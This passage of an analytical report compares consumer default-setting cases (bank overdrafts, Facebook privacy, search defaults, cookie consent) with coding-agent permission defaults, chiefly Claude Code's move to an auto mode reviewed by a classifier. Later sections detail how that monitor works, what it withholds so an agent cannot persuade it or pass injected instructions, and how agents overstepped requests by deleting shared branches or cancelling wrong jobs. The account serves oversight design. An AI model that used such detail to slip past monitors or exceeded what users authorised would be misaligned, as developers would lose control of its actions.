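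In 2010, regulators reversed the default so that a bank could charge for these overdrafts only if the customer had agreed to coverage beforehand. The regulators cited the pension research and expected most people to stay with the new default. They also anticipated resistance, so they required customers to take an active step to agree and prohibited banks from giving worse account terms to those who did not.

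Banks that pursued overdraft revenue still got many customers to sign up. A few months after the change, one large bank reported that 53% of existing customers who had overdrawn at least ten times a year had agreed to coverage. The share was 41% among those with four to nine overdrafts a year and 21% among those with fewer. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new accounts. Total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, by one estimate, though this includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover.

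The default looked much stronger when regulators counted every account. At the large banks that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied, customers had agreed to coverage on only 15% of all accounts by the end of 2010. But before the rule, about 14% of customers had incurred over 90% of overdraft fees. Banks could leave most people in the default and still recover much of their income by persuading the few who overdrew often to accept coverage.

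Banks got customers to leave the default by reversing what normally keeps people in it. Customers could agree by ticking a box on a stamped reply card or pressing a button at a cash machine. Declining took more persistence because the letters, calls and on-screen offers kept coming. *When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013) describes banks as making it more burdensome to keep the default than to leave it. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

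Banks also presented coverage as something customers already owned. One advertisement read "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Some banks stationed employees beside cash machines to recommend coverage, so that customers would follow the bank's advice instead of treating the default as advice.

Surveys cited by Willis cast doubt on the idea that many customers signed up simply because they wanted overdraft coverage. More than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Among those who had signed up, 60% said they did so partly to avoid a fee for declined purchases. No such fee existed, which suggests that their choice was not an informed one. The size of the marketing's effect is uncertain because much of the evidence about sales tactics comes from consumer groups, journalists and individual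 complaints, and nobody compared similar customers with and without the marketing.

Willis concludes that customers will opt out of a protective default when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to them, the choice is confusing and they are unsure what they want. If a regulator made manual approval the default for coding agents, a vendor that charges by usage could lose revenue. The vendor also designs the screen where the developer works and can suggest another mode at every prompt. If the settings were also confusing and the users inexperienced, all four conditions could hold.

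The analogy has limits. Overdraft coverage mostly cost customers money, whereas an agent that stops less often saves its user time, so developers may switch away from manual approval without any persuasion. A vendor that sets the default itself can also change it for everyone who has not chosen a setting, without having to talk users out of one that reduces its revenue. Companies' use of that power over privacy settings is a closer precedent.

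### Leaving manual approval

Until August 2026, Claude Code started in manual approval mode by default. Anthropic's February study therefore shows how users' behavior under a restrictive default changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic took this as a sign that users come to trust the agent as they gain experience.

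The curve compares users at different stages, so it also reflects who keeps using the product. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before then. The rise from 20% to 40% does not necessarily mean that the typical user becomes twice as permissive.

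Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who can refuse an action at a prompt has less need to interrupt.

But interruptions are a poor measure of safety supervision. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. The increase in interruptions shows that many of these users still pay attention, but not that they catch the harmful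 actions an approval prompt would have shown them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a second set of figures, which describes settings as of June 2026. The post announced the end of the manual default for most subscribers.

| What users did | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
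| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so a rule that allows every Python command gives the agent nearly as much freedom as one that allows any shell command.

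It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of users (48% of 49.5%) wrote a broad rule. Either way, a substantial minority had given up most of the protection of manual approval while nominally still in that mode.

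The other two figures are also easy to misread. The 62% includes both people who routinely turn off every safeguard and people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. If 10 developers each ran 30 sessions a month in bypass mode and 90 each ran 10 in manual approval, bypass mode would account for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, even though only 10% of the developers used it.

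Anthropic published these numbers to argue for a new default and gave little detail about how it collected them. They are still the most direct evidence of how users of a major agent treated its permission settings.

Keeping manual approval takes effort, unlike keeping most of the defaults in the research. An employee who keeps the standard pension contribution has nothing further to do, but a developer who keeps manual approval has to answer prompt after prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways that users avoided the prompts: a sandbox, which takes work to configure, and bypass mode, which takes one launch option. The wish to avoid effort normally keeps people in a default, but it pushes them away from manual approval, and would do so even if the vendor did nothing to discourage its use.

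Independent research also suggests that people tire of permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of those 107 respondents, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they suggest that a sizeable group wants the prompts.

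Users' clicks are also an uncertain guide to what they want. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set standing rules in advance, participants mostly chose to have the agent ask. People may prefer beforehand to decide case by case, but then click through the requests when there are dozens of them. An option such as "don't ask again" turns one of those clicks into a lasting instruction.

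### Newcomers and heavy users

These figures can support the view that an agent's default settings have only a weak influence on how people use it. Most people in the June data had loosened at least one restriction, and heavy users had often stopped manually approving actions altogether. If developers adjust the agent to suit themselves, the vendor's choice of default affects little beyond their first few weeks of use.

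But measuring a default's effect requires knowing what the same people would have done under the alternative, not just how many people leave the default. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of newcomers' sessions would run without manual approval if auto mode were the default, compared with about 20% under the manual default. The choice of default would then change how 70% of those sessions run, however many people later switched. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to different defaults in either dataset, so the true difference is unknown. It notes that the manual default pushed new users towards approving each action, and that part of the later shift may come from people configuring the product to suit themselves.

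The evidence suggests that defaults strongly affect newcomers. About four-fifths of their sessions kept at least some manual approval, even though every prompt gave them a reason to change the setting. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of its users in mid-February had arrived within a few weeks. A default that influences only new users can still govern a large share of all use if many new users keep arriving.

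In June, 38% of users had never tried bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. They may have preferred manual approval, used the agent too little to be annoyed, or been unaware of the alternatives. Only the last two groups depend on the default, and Anthropic's figures do not separate them from those who preferred manual approval.

The default mattered less for heavy users, which reduces what a vendor can earn by loosening it. In the invented example from the previous section, a developer's monthly bill rose 71%, from $84 with prompts to $144 without them. If 40% of heavy users already work without prompts, their average bill is $108, and moving everyone to the looser mode raises it by only 33%. If 20% of newcomers already work without prompts, the same change raises their average bill by 50%, from $96 to $144. These increases are upper limits for metered customers. Heavy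 users may still bring in more money in total, as frequent overdrafters did for banks, but many had left the manual default before Anthropic changed it.

The default also influenced which settings people switched to. Developers who found manual approval intolerable often chose bypass mode or wrote broad rules, both of which may have removed far more checks than necessary. A restrictive default can therefore leave some users with less protection than a moderate one would. The difference depends on whether those users were reading the approval prompts and how well the moderate default works.

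Developers are likely to stick with auto mode more than they did with manual approval. Keeping it takes no repeated effort, and Anthropic's decision to make it standard amounts to a recommendation. With manual approval, developers see a reminder of permissions and a way to loosen them at every prompt, while those using auto mode have little reason to think about permissions if their agent is rarely blocked. Anthropic shows a notice to users who have never set a mode, but after that, someone who would have preferred to approve each action has to remember that the option exists.

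## What do privacy defaults show about companies choosing for their users?

Software companies usually choose their own defaults, unlike the banks in the overdraft case, and they sometimes change settings that users had already chosen. They have done this with privacy settings for years, and lawsuits and outside researchers have produced better figures on the results than are yet available for agents.

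### Facebook makes profiles more public

In December 2009, Facebook required every user to click through a notice called the Privacy Wizard. For each of ten kinds of profile information, such as photos and birthdays, people had to choose between a setting that Facebook "recommended" and their "Old Settings". For posts, Facebook had preselected "Everyone".

Facebook promised that its privacy wizard would give users more control, but in some respects they lost it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), Facebook had just reclassified names, profile pictures, friend lists and some other details as public information, which users could no longer hide with their old settings. About 586,000 people had blocked their friends' apps from seeing anything about them. Facebook overrode that choice for the newly public details and did not adequately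 tell them so in the wizard.

Public profiles could indirectly benefit Facebook by giving visitors more to look at and outside apps more to work with, which could help the site grow. Facebook earned money from advertising, but it did not need public profiles to target the ads because its privacy policy already allowed it to use details that people had hidden from other users.

Facebook said that 35% of people who had never edited their privacy settings did so when the wizard appeared. That is a high rate for a settings page, but it implies that about two-thirds of this group accepted the settings Facebook had selected.

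In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 early Facebook members at Carnegie Mellon University and recorded what a stranger in the same university network could see. The share who showed their hometown fell from 79% in 2005 to 14% in October 2009. It then rose to 33% by November 2010 and 41% by May 2011. Favourite music and high school followed a similar path.

Throughout the period, fewer and fewer users showed their birthdates and political views publicly. The researchers attributed the reversal to Facebook because users who had stopped caring about privacy would probably have shown more of this information too. But the study had no comparison group, and Facebook introduced another redesign in April 2010, so the panel data cannot isolate the wizard's effect.

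Cavusoglu and Airoldi (2016) compared users' behaviour just before and after the December change and also found a jump in posting and disclosure. They studied the change as an introduction of finer privacy controls, so another possible explanation is that people share more when they feel in control, whatever the default.

Some users later became more private again. NYU-Poly's *Facebook Users Take a Sharp Turn Toward Privacy* reports that, among 1.4 million New York City users studied, the share who hid their friend list rose from 17% in March 2010 to 53% in June 2011. Facebook had simplified its settings in between, after months of bad press, and the researchers credited both for the rise. They also found more people hiding their hometowns, whereas more of the Carnegie Mellon panel were showing theirs. The New York study looked at what the general public could see, so both results can be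 right.

Nearly two years after the wizard appeared, the FTC (2011) announced a settlement with Facebook. The company admitted no violation but agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy preferences and to undergo independent audits for 20 years. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Facebook* (EPIC, 2012) records that EPIC, a privacy group whose complaints had helped start the case, asked for stronger terms. The order protected choices people had already made but did not specify which default Facebook should give new users.

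The dispute over apps continued after the order. The US Justice Department later alleged in a complaint that people could stop their friends' apps from collecting their data only on a page separate from the main privacy settings. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle the case.

### Google pays to be the default

The company whose search engine is the default on a phone or browser receives a person's searches unless that person changes the setting. Google paid $26.3 billion for that position in 2021, according to PYMNTS. PhoneArena's *Federal judge rules that Google runs a monopoly* reports that Apple received $20 billion in 2022 and that its share was 36% of the advertising revenue from Safari searches.

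In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly and that its default search agreements shut rivals out of a substantial part of the market (Bloomberg Government, *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*, 2024). Google has always argued that people use it because it is better and can switch with a click. Its payments to be the default show that it valued the position, but not how many users it would lose without the payments, because part of what it paid for was keeping competitors from buying the position.

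Mehta's 2025 ruling on remedies prohibited exclusive contracts but let Google go on paying to be the default. Analysts quoted by Quartz called it a win for Apple, which would keep receiving the money and could renegotiate the default every year. Both sides appealed, and more than two years after Google lost, it can still make these payments. The government asked the appeals court to stop the revenue sharing (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and Google asked it to overturn the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

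In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested what users would do if the default changed. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom mostly used Google, and tracked their searches through a browser extension. One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group picked Microsoft's Bing.

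The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back. After two months, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing, which is about 37% of everyone who got the offer (0.81 × 0.46). Of those who stayed, 38% said they did so because they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered.

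The same default therefore kept some people with a product they had come to like and others with one they did not want. In the researchers' model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. Asking new users of Google's Chrome to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. The study excluded phones, and its participants were better educated and richer than the US population. Microsoft supplied data, three of the five authors had worked at its research arm, and a fourth had consulted for Google.

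Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default works largely by keeping people from trying the alternative. Defaults for agents could have the same effect. A developer who starts in auto mode may never see what manual approval would have shown them, and one who starts in manual approval may never learn how reliable automated review is.

### Apple and Microsoft ask first

Until 2021, iPhone apps could read the phone's advertising identifier, which companies used to track people across apps, unless the owner had turned this off in settings. Apple reversed the default that April with App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to show a prompt and get permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites.

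Estimates of how many people agreed ranged from under a fifth to nearly half, depending on which apps and users the analytics companies Flurry and AppsFlyer counted. Even by the higher estimate, most people refused when asked. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

Asking people directly changed few people's choice of search engine, but it greatly reduced tracking by apps. One likely reason is that most people wanted Google, while many had never wanted apps to follow them. The wording may also have mattered, because Apple wrote the question and used the word "track", which an advertiser would not have chosen.

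A cautious default can also serve the company that sets it. Apple gave up little by protecting its customers from other companies' tracking, because it makes most of its money from devices and services, and it sells advertising in its own App Store. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it introduced the tracking prompts. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that the design burdened other companies' apps more than necessary.

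Microsoft changed the default for its Windows feature Recall to opt-in before releasing it to the public. Recall, announced in May 2024, regularly saves images of the screen so that people can search for things they have seen. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that security experts compared it to a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The plan had also attracted regulatory scrutiny in Britain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows’ Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024).

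Microsoft made Recall opt-in eighteen days after announcing it. *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) also announced extra encryption and a sign-in check, and an update six days later postponed the general release. Microsoft released Recall more widely in April 2025, still off by default. No good public figure exists for how many people turned it on.

Microsoft said that Recall kept its images on the computer and never sent them to the company. If so, Microsoft did not stand to gain data by having Recall on by default. It did have a new line of computers to sell, and Recall was one of their main attractions. A feature that owners have to turn on is harder to show off, but switching Recall to off by default did not cut off an existing source of income.

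Much later, in May 2014, Facebook also adopted a more cautious default by setting the audience for new users' first post to Friends instead of Public. Facebook (2014) explained that accidentally sharing with everyone was much worse than accidentally sharing only with friends. Existing users instead got a tool for reviewing their settings. Facebook could see the posts under either setting.

### Anthropic's training switch and European law

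In August 2025, Anthropic changed its default for training on chats from its consumer plans. It had trained on these chats only if users opted in, and would now do so unless they opted out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). The change covered Claude Code sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not business customers under commercial terms.

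Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button. A switch for training appeared below it in smaller print and was already on, according to techyes. Someone who pressed the button without reading further agreed to both the new terms and the training. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gives 28 September as the deadline for choosing. Anthropic later extended this to 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

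Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) argues that training on users' conversations would make its models safer and more capable, and stresses that people can change the setting at any time. It also extends storage from 30 days to five years for those who allow training. Anthropic clearly benefits, since these conversations are valuable training material, while each user gets only a tiny share of any improvement. No public count shows how many people left the setting on.

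European law restricts defaults of this kind. Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires that by default a company process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A default also must not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person acts. Facebook's preselected "Everyone" setting in 2009 closely resembles what the rule now forbids.

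Article 25(2) allows default settings that are less private than they could be. A map app needs its user's location to give directions, so it may use the location for that purpose. How much data a company may use by default depends largely on how narrowly it has to define its purpose.

Under a separate rule, consent must be an active choice. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery in 2013 with a pre-ticked box that allowed it to place cookies, small files that let companies recognise a visitor's browser. Anyone who objected had to untick the box. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that this was not valid consent. A company cannot tell whether a person who leaves the box ticked has agreed or never read the text beside it. The GDPR's explanatory text also states that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

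A preset training switch may still be lawful in Europe despite the ruling if the company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent. The company would have to justify that interest and show that people's rights do not outweigh it, and people could object to the processing.

Even when companies must ask users for consent, they choose how to ask. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups from the five leading suppliers on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% of the sites met three basic conditions: they had no pre-ticked boxes, counted only a clear action as consent, and made refusing as easy as accepting.

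The researchers then ran an experiment in which 40 people saw different pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse by opening another page. Showing more detailed choices on the first page reduced consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the website or sat at its edge made no clear difference.

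Forty people is a small sample, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But everyone had the same legal right to refuse, and one extra click changed what many of them did. An agent's approval prompt can be designed the same way. For example, "Yes, and don't ask again" can appear beside "Yes", while the option to revoke that permission is in a settings file.

### Whose interests did the defaults serve?

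Facebook, Google and Anthropic each chose or paid for a default that brought them data, attention or revenue. Each time, people could choose something else, at least in part, and the company cited that choice in its defence. Facebook's wizard offered "more control", and Microsoft and Anthropic used similar language, telling people they were "always in control". This was true of Anthropic's switch, which people could turn off, but control over a setting helps only those who know it exists and have a reason to look at it.

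The cases also suggest that companies give up a default more readily when less money depends on it. Microsoft changed Recall within three weeks, before release. Facebook's settlement took almost two years, and the US government sued Google in 2020 over payments that continue today. But Microsoft may also have acted quickly because Recall's critics were security experts whose opinion matters to its business customers, and because it could change an unreleased feature without disrupting anyone.

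In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) draws the harsher lesson that courts found Google guilty of serious offences and then left it with the means to continue. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments similarly argued on appeal that Google would stay free to buy future defaults with the profits of its past conduct.

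Some of the evidence does not fit a simple story of companies exploiting their users. Apple's cautious default hurt its rivals more than it hurt Apple. Facebook's 2014 change protected new users without a new order from a regulator, though Facebook may also have gained from it, because people who fear embarrassing themselves post less. Most people in the search experiment stayed with Google when they had to choose. A company can profit from a default that its users would have picked anyway, so to tell whether it has taken advantage of them, we need to know what they choose when both options are easy to select and they understand the difference.

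Whether a company overrides users' earlier choices also matters. The FTC's case against Facebook was strongest where Facebook made public what people had deliberately hidden. Anthropic at least required existing users to respond to its pop-up before it changed anything for them. A company that moves developers to a new agent permission mode would override an earlier choice if a developer had written manual approval into a settings file, but not if the developer had never chosen a mode.

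### Where agents differ

Data collection mainly serves the company. People may get better recommendations or a free product in return, but someone who refuses tracking can usually keep using the app as before. An agent that stops less often saves its user time, so a vendor that loosens the default may be giving developers what they want. The change can also raise the vendor's revenue, but because users may benefit too, that profit is weaker evidence against the default than it would be for data collection.

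A cautious privacy setting also takes much less attention than manually approving an agent's actions, because a person can choose the setting once and forget it. Suppose that each approval prompt takes 10 seconds, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the developer notices half of the harmful ones. The developer would then prevent one harmful action per 20,000 prompts, which take about 56 hours to answer. The prompts save time overall only if that action would have taken up more than 56 hours of work.

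A bad edit that the developer can undo in a minute does far too little harm to justify a prompt, but a deleted customer database could easily do enough. Facebook's argument from 2014, that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, therefore supports asking before an agent does something drastic, but not before every edit. The numbers here are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of harmful actions that people notice. If that share fell from a half to a tenth, the harm would have to amount to about 280 hours of lost time to justify the same prompt.

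Cookie pop-ups are the closest privacy equivalent to approval prompts, because both repeatedly interrupt people who are trying to do something else. But people who refuse cookies can usually still read the page, whereas refusing an agent's request often stops the task. This gives users a reason to say yes even when the buttons are equally easy to press, so a vendor can get a high approval rate without a manipulative design.

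An agent's mistakes are also often easier to notice and trace than privacy harms. Few people can trace a lost job offer to a friend list that Facebook made public, and the harms in the FTC's complaint were mostly risks of that kind. A developer whose agent deletes a folder may notice within minutes, know what caused it and tell other developers. This gives agent vendors a stronger commercial reason to avoid serious accidents than a social network has to avoid exposing its users. That reason is weaker for mistakes that stay hidden, such as a leaked password or a weakened security check, so the privacy cases are a better guide to those.

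Privacy defaults also differ from autonomy defaults in what they cost the company. Showing a profile to more people cost Facebook almost nothing, so a more open default had little downside for it until regulators and the press objected. An agent vendor's computing costs rise with the work its agent does.

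## How have agent defaults changed since 2025?

Most coding agents began with manual approval, and their vendors have moved away from it at different speeds. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and in most of its other apps from late October. GitHub and Amazon introduced it that autumn as an opt-in feature. OpenAI offers it in Codex, where it was off by default in mid-2026.

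| Product | Original default | Latest default | Where it applies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | Manual approval | Auto mode | All plans and cloud providers, except organisations with health-privacy settings | Users; administrators can set the starting mode or disable auto mode |
| Claude Code, unattended | Manual approval | Manual approval, so unapproved actions fail | All plans and cloud providers | Whoever sets up the run |
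| Most other Claude apps | Approval of each action | Auto mode, from late October 2026 | Pro, Max and Team plans | Users, at least in Claude Science |
| Codex | Approval of edits and commands | Sandbox, with prompts for going outside it; automated review off (mid-2026) | Version-controlled projects | Users |
| ChatGPT agent | Agent asks before consequential actions | No permission settings for the browser (mid-2026) | Remote browser | OpenAI |
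| GitHub Copilot | Manual approval | Manual approval; automated review optional | Command line, Copilot app and VS Code | Users; enterprise administrators can set the default or block modes |
| Amazon's Kiro | Manual approval | Manual approval; automated review optional | All plans, with review for paid users only | Users |

### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). It started in manual approval mode. Anthropic later called that default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged its main drawback, that a developer could not start a large task and walk away.

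Anthropic introduced automated review on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). An administrator had to approve the mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. A developer then had to launch Claude Code with a special option and select the mode. Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments at the time.

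Over the next four months, Anthropic removed most of these barriers. On 16 April, it dropped the launch option and opened auto mode to Max subscribers using its Opus 4.7 model, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Pro subscribers got access in the third week of May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Anthropic then extended access to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to its *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). In July, those customers no longer had to opt in before selecting the mode, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). Auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

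Anthropic also renamed the manual approval mode, which was called "default" until early July. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, lists the new name as "Manual". The old name would have made little sense once another mode became the default.

Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August. It took effect for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and Hall confirmed this the same day in *PSA* (2026). The change came less than five months after the research preview and five weeks after general availability. Developers who had not updated Claude Code stayed in Manual mode, because only newer versions have the new default.

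Anthropic kept auto mode optional for longer for enterprise and API customers so that administrators could review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default "in the coming month", but took longer than that. The change came with version 2.1.283, and Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates an earlier version, 2.1.277, to 18 September, six weeks after the announcement.

Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless someone has chosen another mode or the model does not support auto mode. The main exception is organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode, although staff can still switch. Since version 2.1.251, an administrator who disables auto mode can also take running sessions out of it. In earlier versions, those sessions stayed in auto mode until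 they ended.

The change then spread beyond coding. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. Auto mode was already the default in Claude Science, Anthropic's app for scientific work. According to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026), auto mode is on wherever it is available, so the app can run code and use outside services without asking about each step. Users can turn it off in the settings.

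### How auto mode decides

For each action, Claude Code works through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles the matter:

1. It applies the developer's own deny, ask and allow rules, apart from the very broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. If no rule applies, it allows actions that only read and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

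The second step has exceptions. Edits to protected files go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. Protected files include Claude Code's own configuration and scripts that run whenever a terminal opens. An agent could edit these to run code later or loosen its own restrictions. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the developer, who can allow or block such reads from then on.

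Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

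In the design that Anthropic published in March, the classifier worked in two stages. It first gave a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reasoned through the case and decided again only if that first answer was to block. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped.

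To judge an action, the classifier considers what it would really do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess what is in the script. Anthropic groups the forbidden actions under four headings:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- trusting something without good reason, such as code from an unknown source
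- skipping review or interfering with other people's work

Authorisation is often harder to judge. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the one with the most similar name. Auto mode should block both actions, because the users' requests did not clearly cover them.

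Anthropic has changed the rules considerably since March, when it described more than twenty block rules. The current documentation lists about 45 kinds of blocked action. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183* records one addition from June, which blocks several git commands that discard unsaved work unless the user asked to discard it. Anthropic has also relaxed at least one rule. In March, the rules blocked pushing directly to the main branch, the shared version of a project that other developers build on. The documentation now lists these pushes as allowed by default, although the classifier still checks their content and the project's own server may refuse them.

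Users can tighten the rules during a session by typing an instruction such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If shortening removes the message, the restriction may stop applying, so a saved deny rule is more reliable.

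Loosening the rules in conversation is harder. A user who wants the agent to overwrite a branch's history has to name the branch, because "you can force-push" is too vague. The approval normally covers one action. Approval in the conversation can't lift some blocks, including the one on sending data outside the organisation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What happens after a block

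When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the restriction. Often the agent finds another approach and continues the task. The developer sees a notification and can open a list of recent blocks to approve a retry.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code then asks the developer for approval. If the developer approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

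At the March error rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks (20 / 0.004), so ordinary errors should rarely trigger the twenty-block limit. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be rarer still if errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a blocked agent often tries something similar next. The three-block limit therefore mostly catches agents that keep attempting the same thing, whether or not the blocks are correct.

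Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Gusto appears in Anthropic's announcement as a satisfied customer, so its experience may not be typical.

If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code generally blocks the action. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off temporarily from its servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode.

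Two further checks cover risks that reviewing actions one at a time could miss. Anthropic scans web pages, files and other tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. When an agent delegates part of a task to another agent, the classifier reviews the assignment, the second agent's actions and its final report. If the report looks suspicious, the first agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

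### How Anthropic moved its users

Anthropic treated users differently depending on whether they had already chosen a mode. It automatically switched those who had never chosen one to auto mode and showed them a notice the first time a session started in that mode. The notice appears once at the top of the session in a terminal, but in VS Code it stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it. Neither version requires an answer, unlike the pop-up Anthropic used in 2025 when it changed its policy on training data.

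People on individual and Team plans who had set another mode in their personal settings were asked once whether they wanted to switch. If they declined, they kept their setting. An employer's default also stayed in place, according to Anthropic. This respected earlier choices better than Facebook's 2009 privacy wizard did.

The question was one-sided because Anthropic asked people who had chosen manual approval whether they would like auto mode, but did not ask people newly placed in auto mode whether they would prefer manual approval. Even in organisations that keep Manual mode because of HIPAA, terminal sessions display a line explaining that auto mode isn't the default and showing which keys turn it on.

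Cost could have been a reason to refuse auto mode, since each review uses some tokens. Until August, the first-use notice warned that auto mode sessions cost slightly more. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the reviews. It then deleted the warning, as NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228* shows. Enterprise and API customers still pay for separate classifier calls, but Anthropic is removing those calls by moving the review into the main model's requests.

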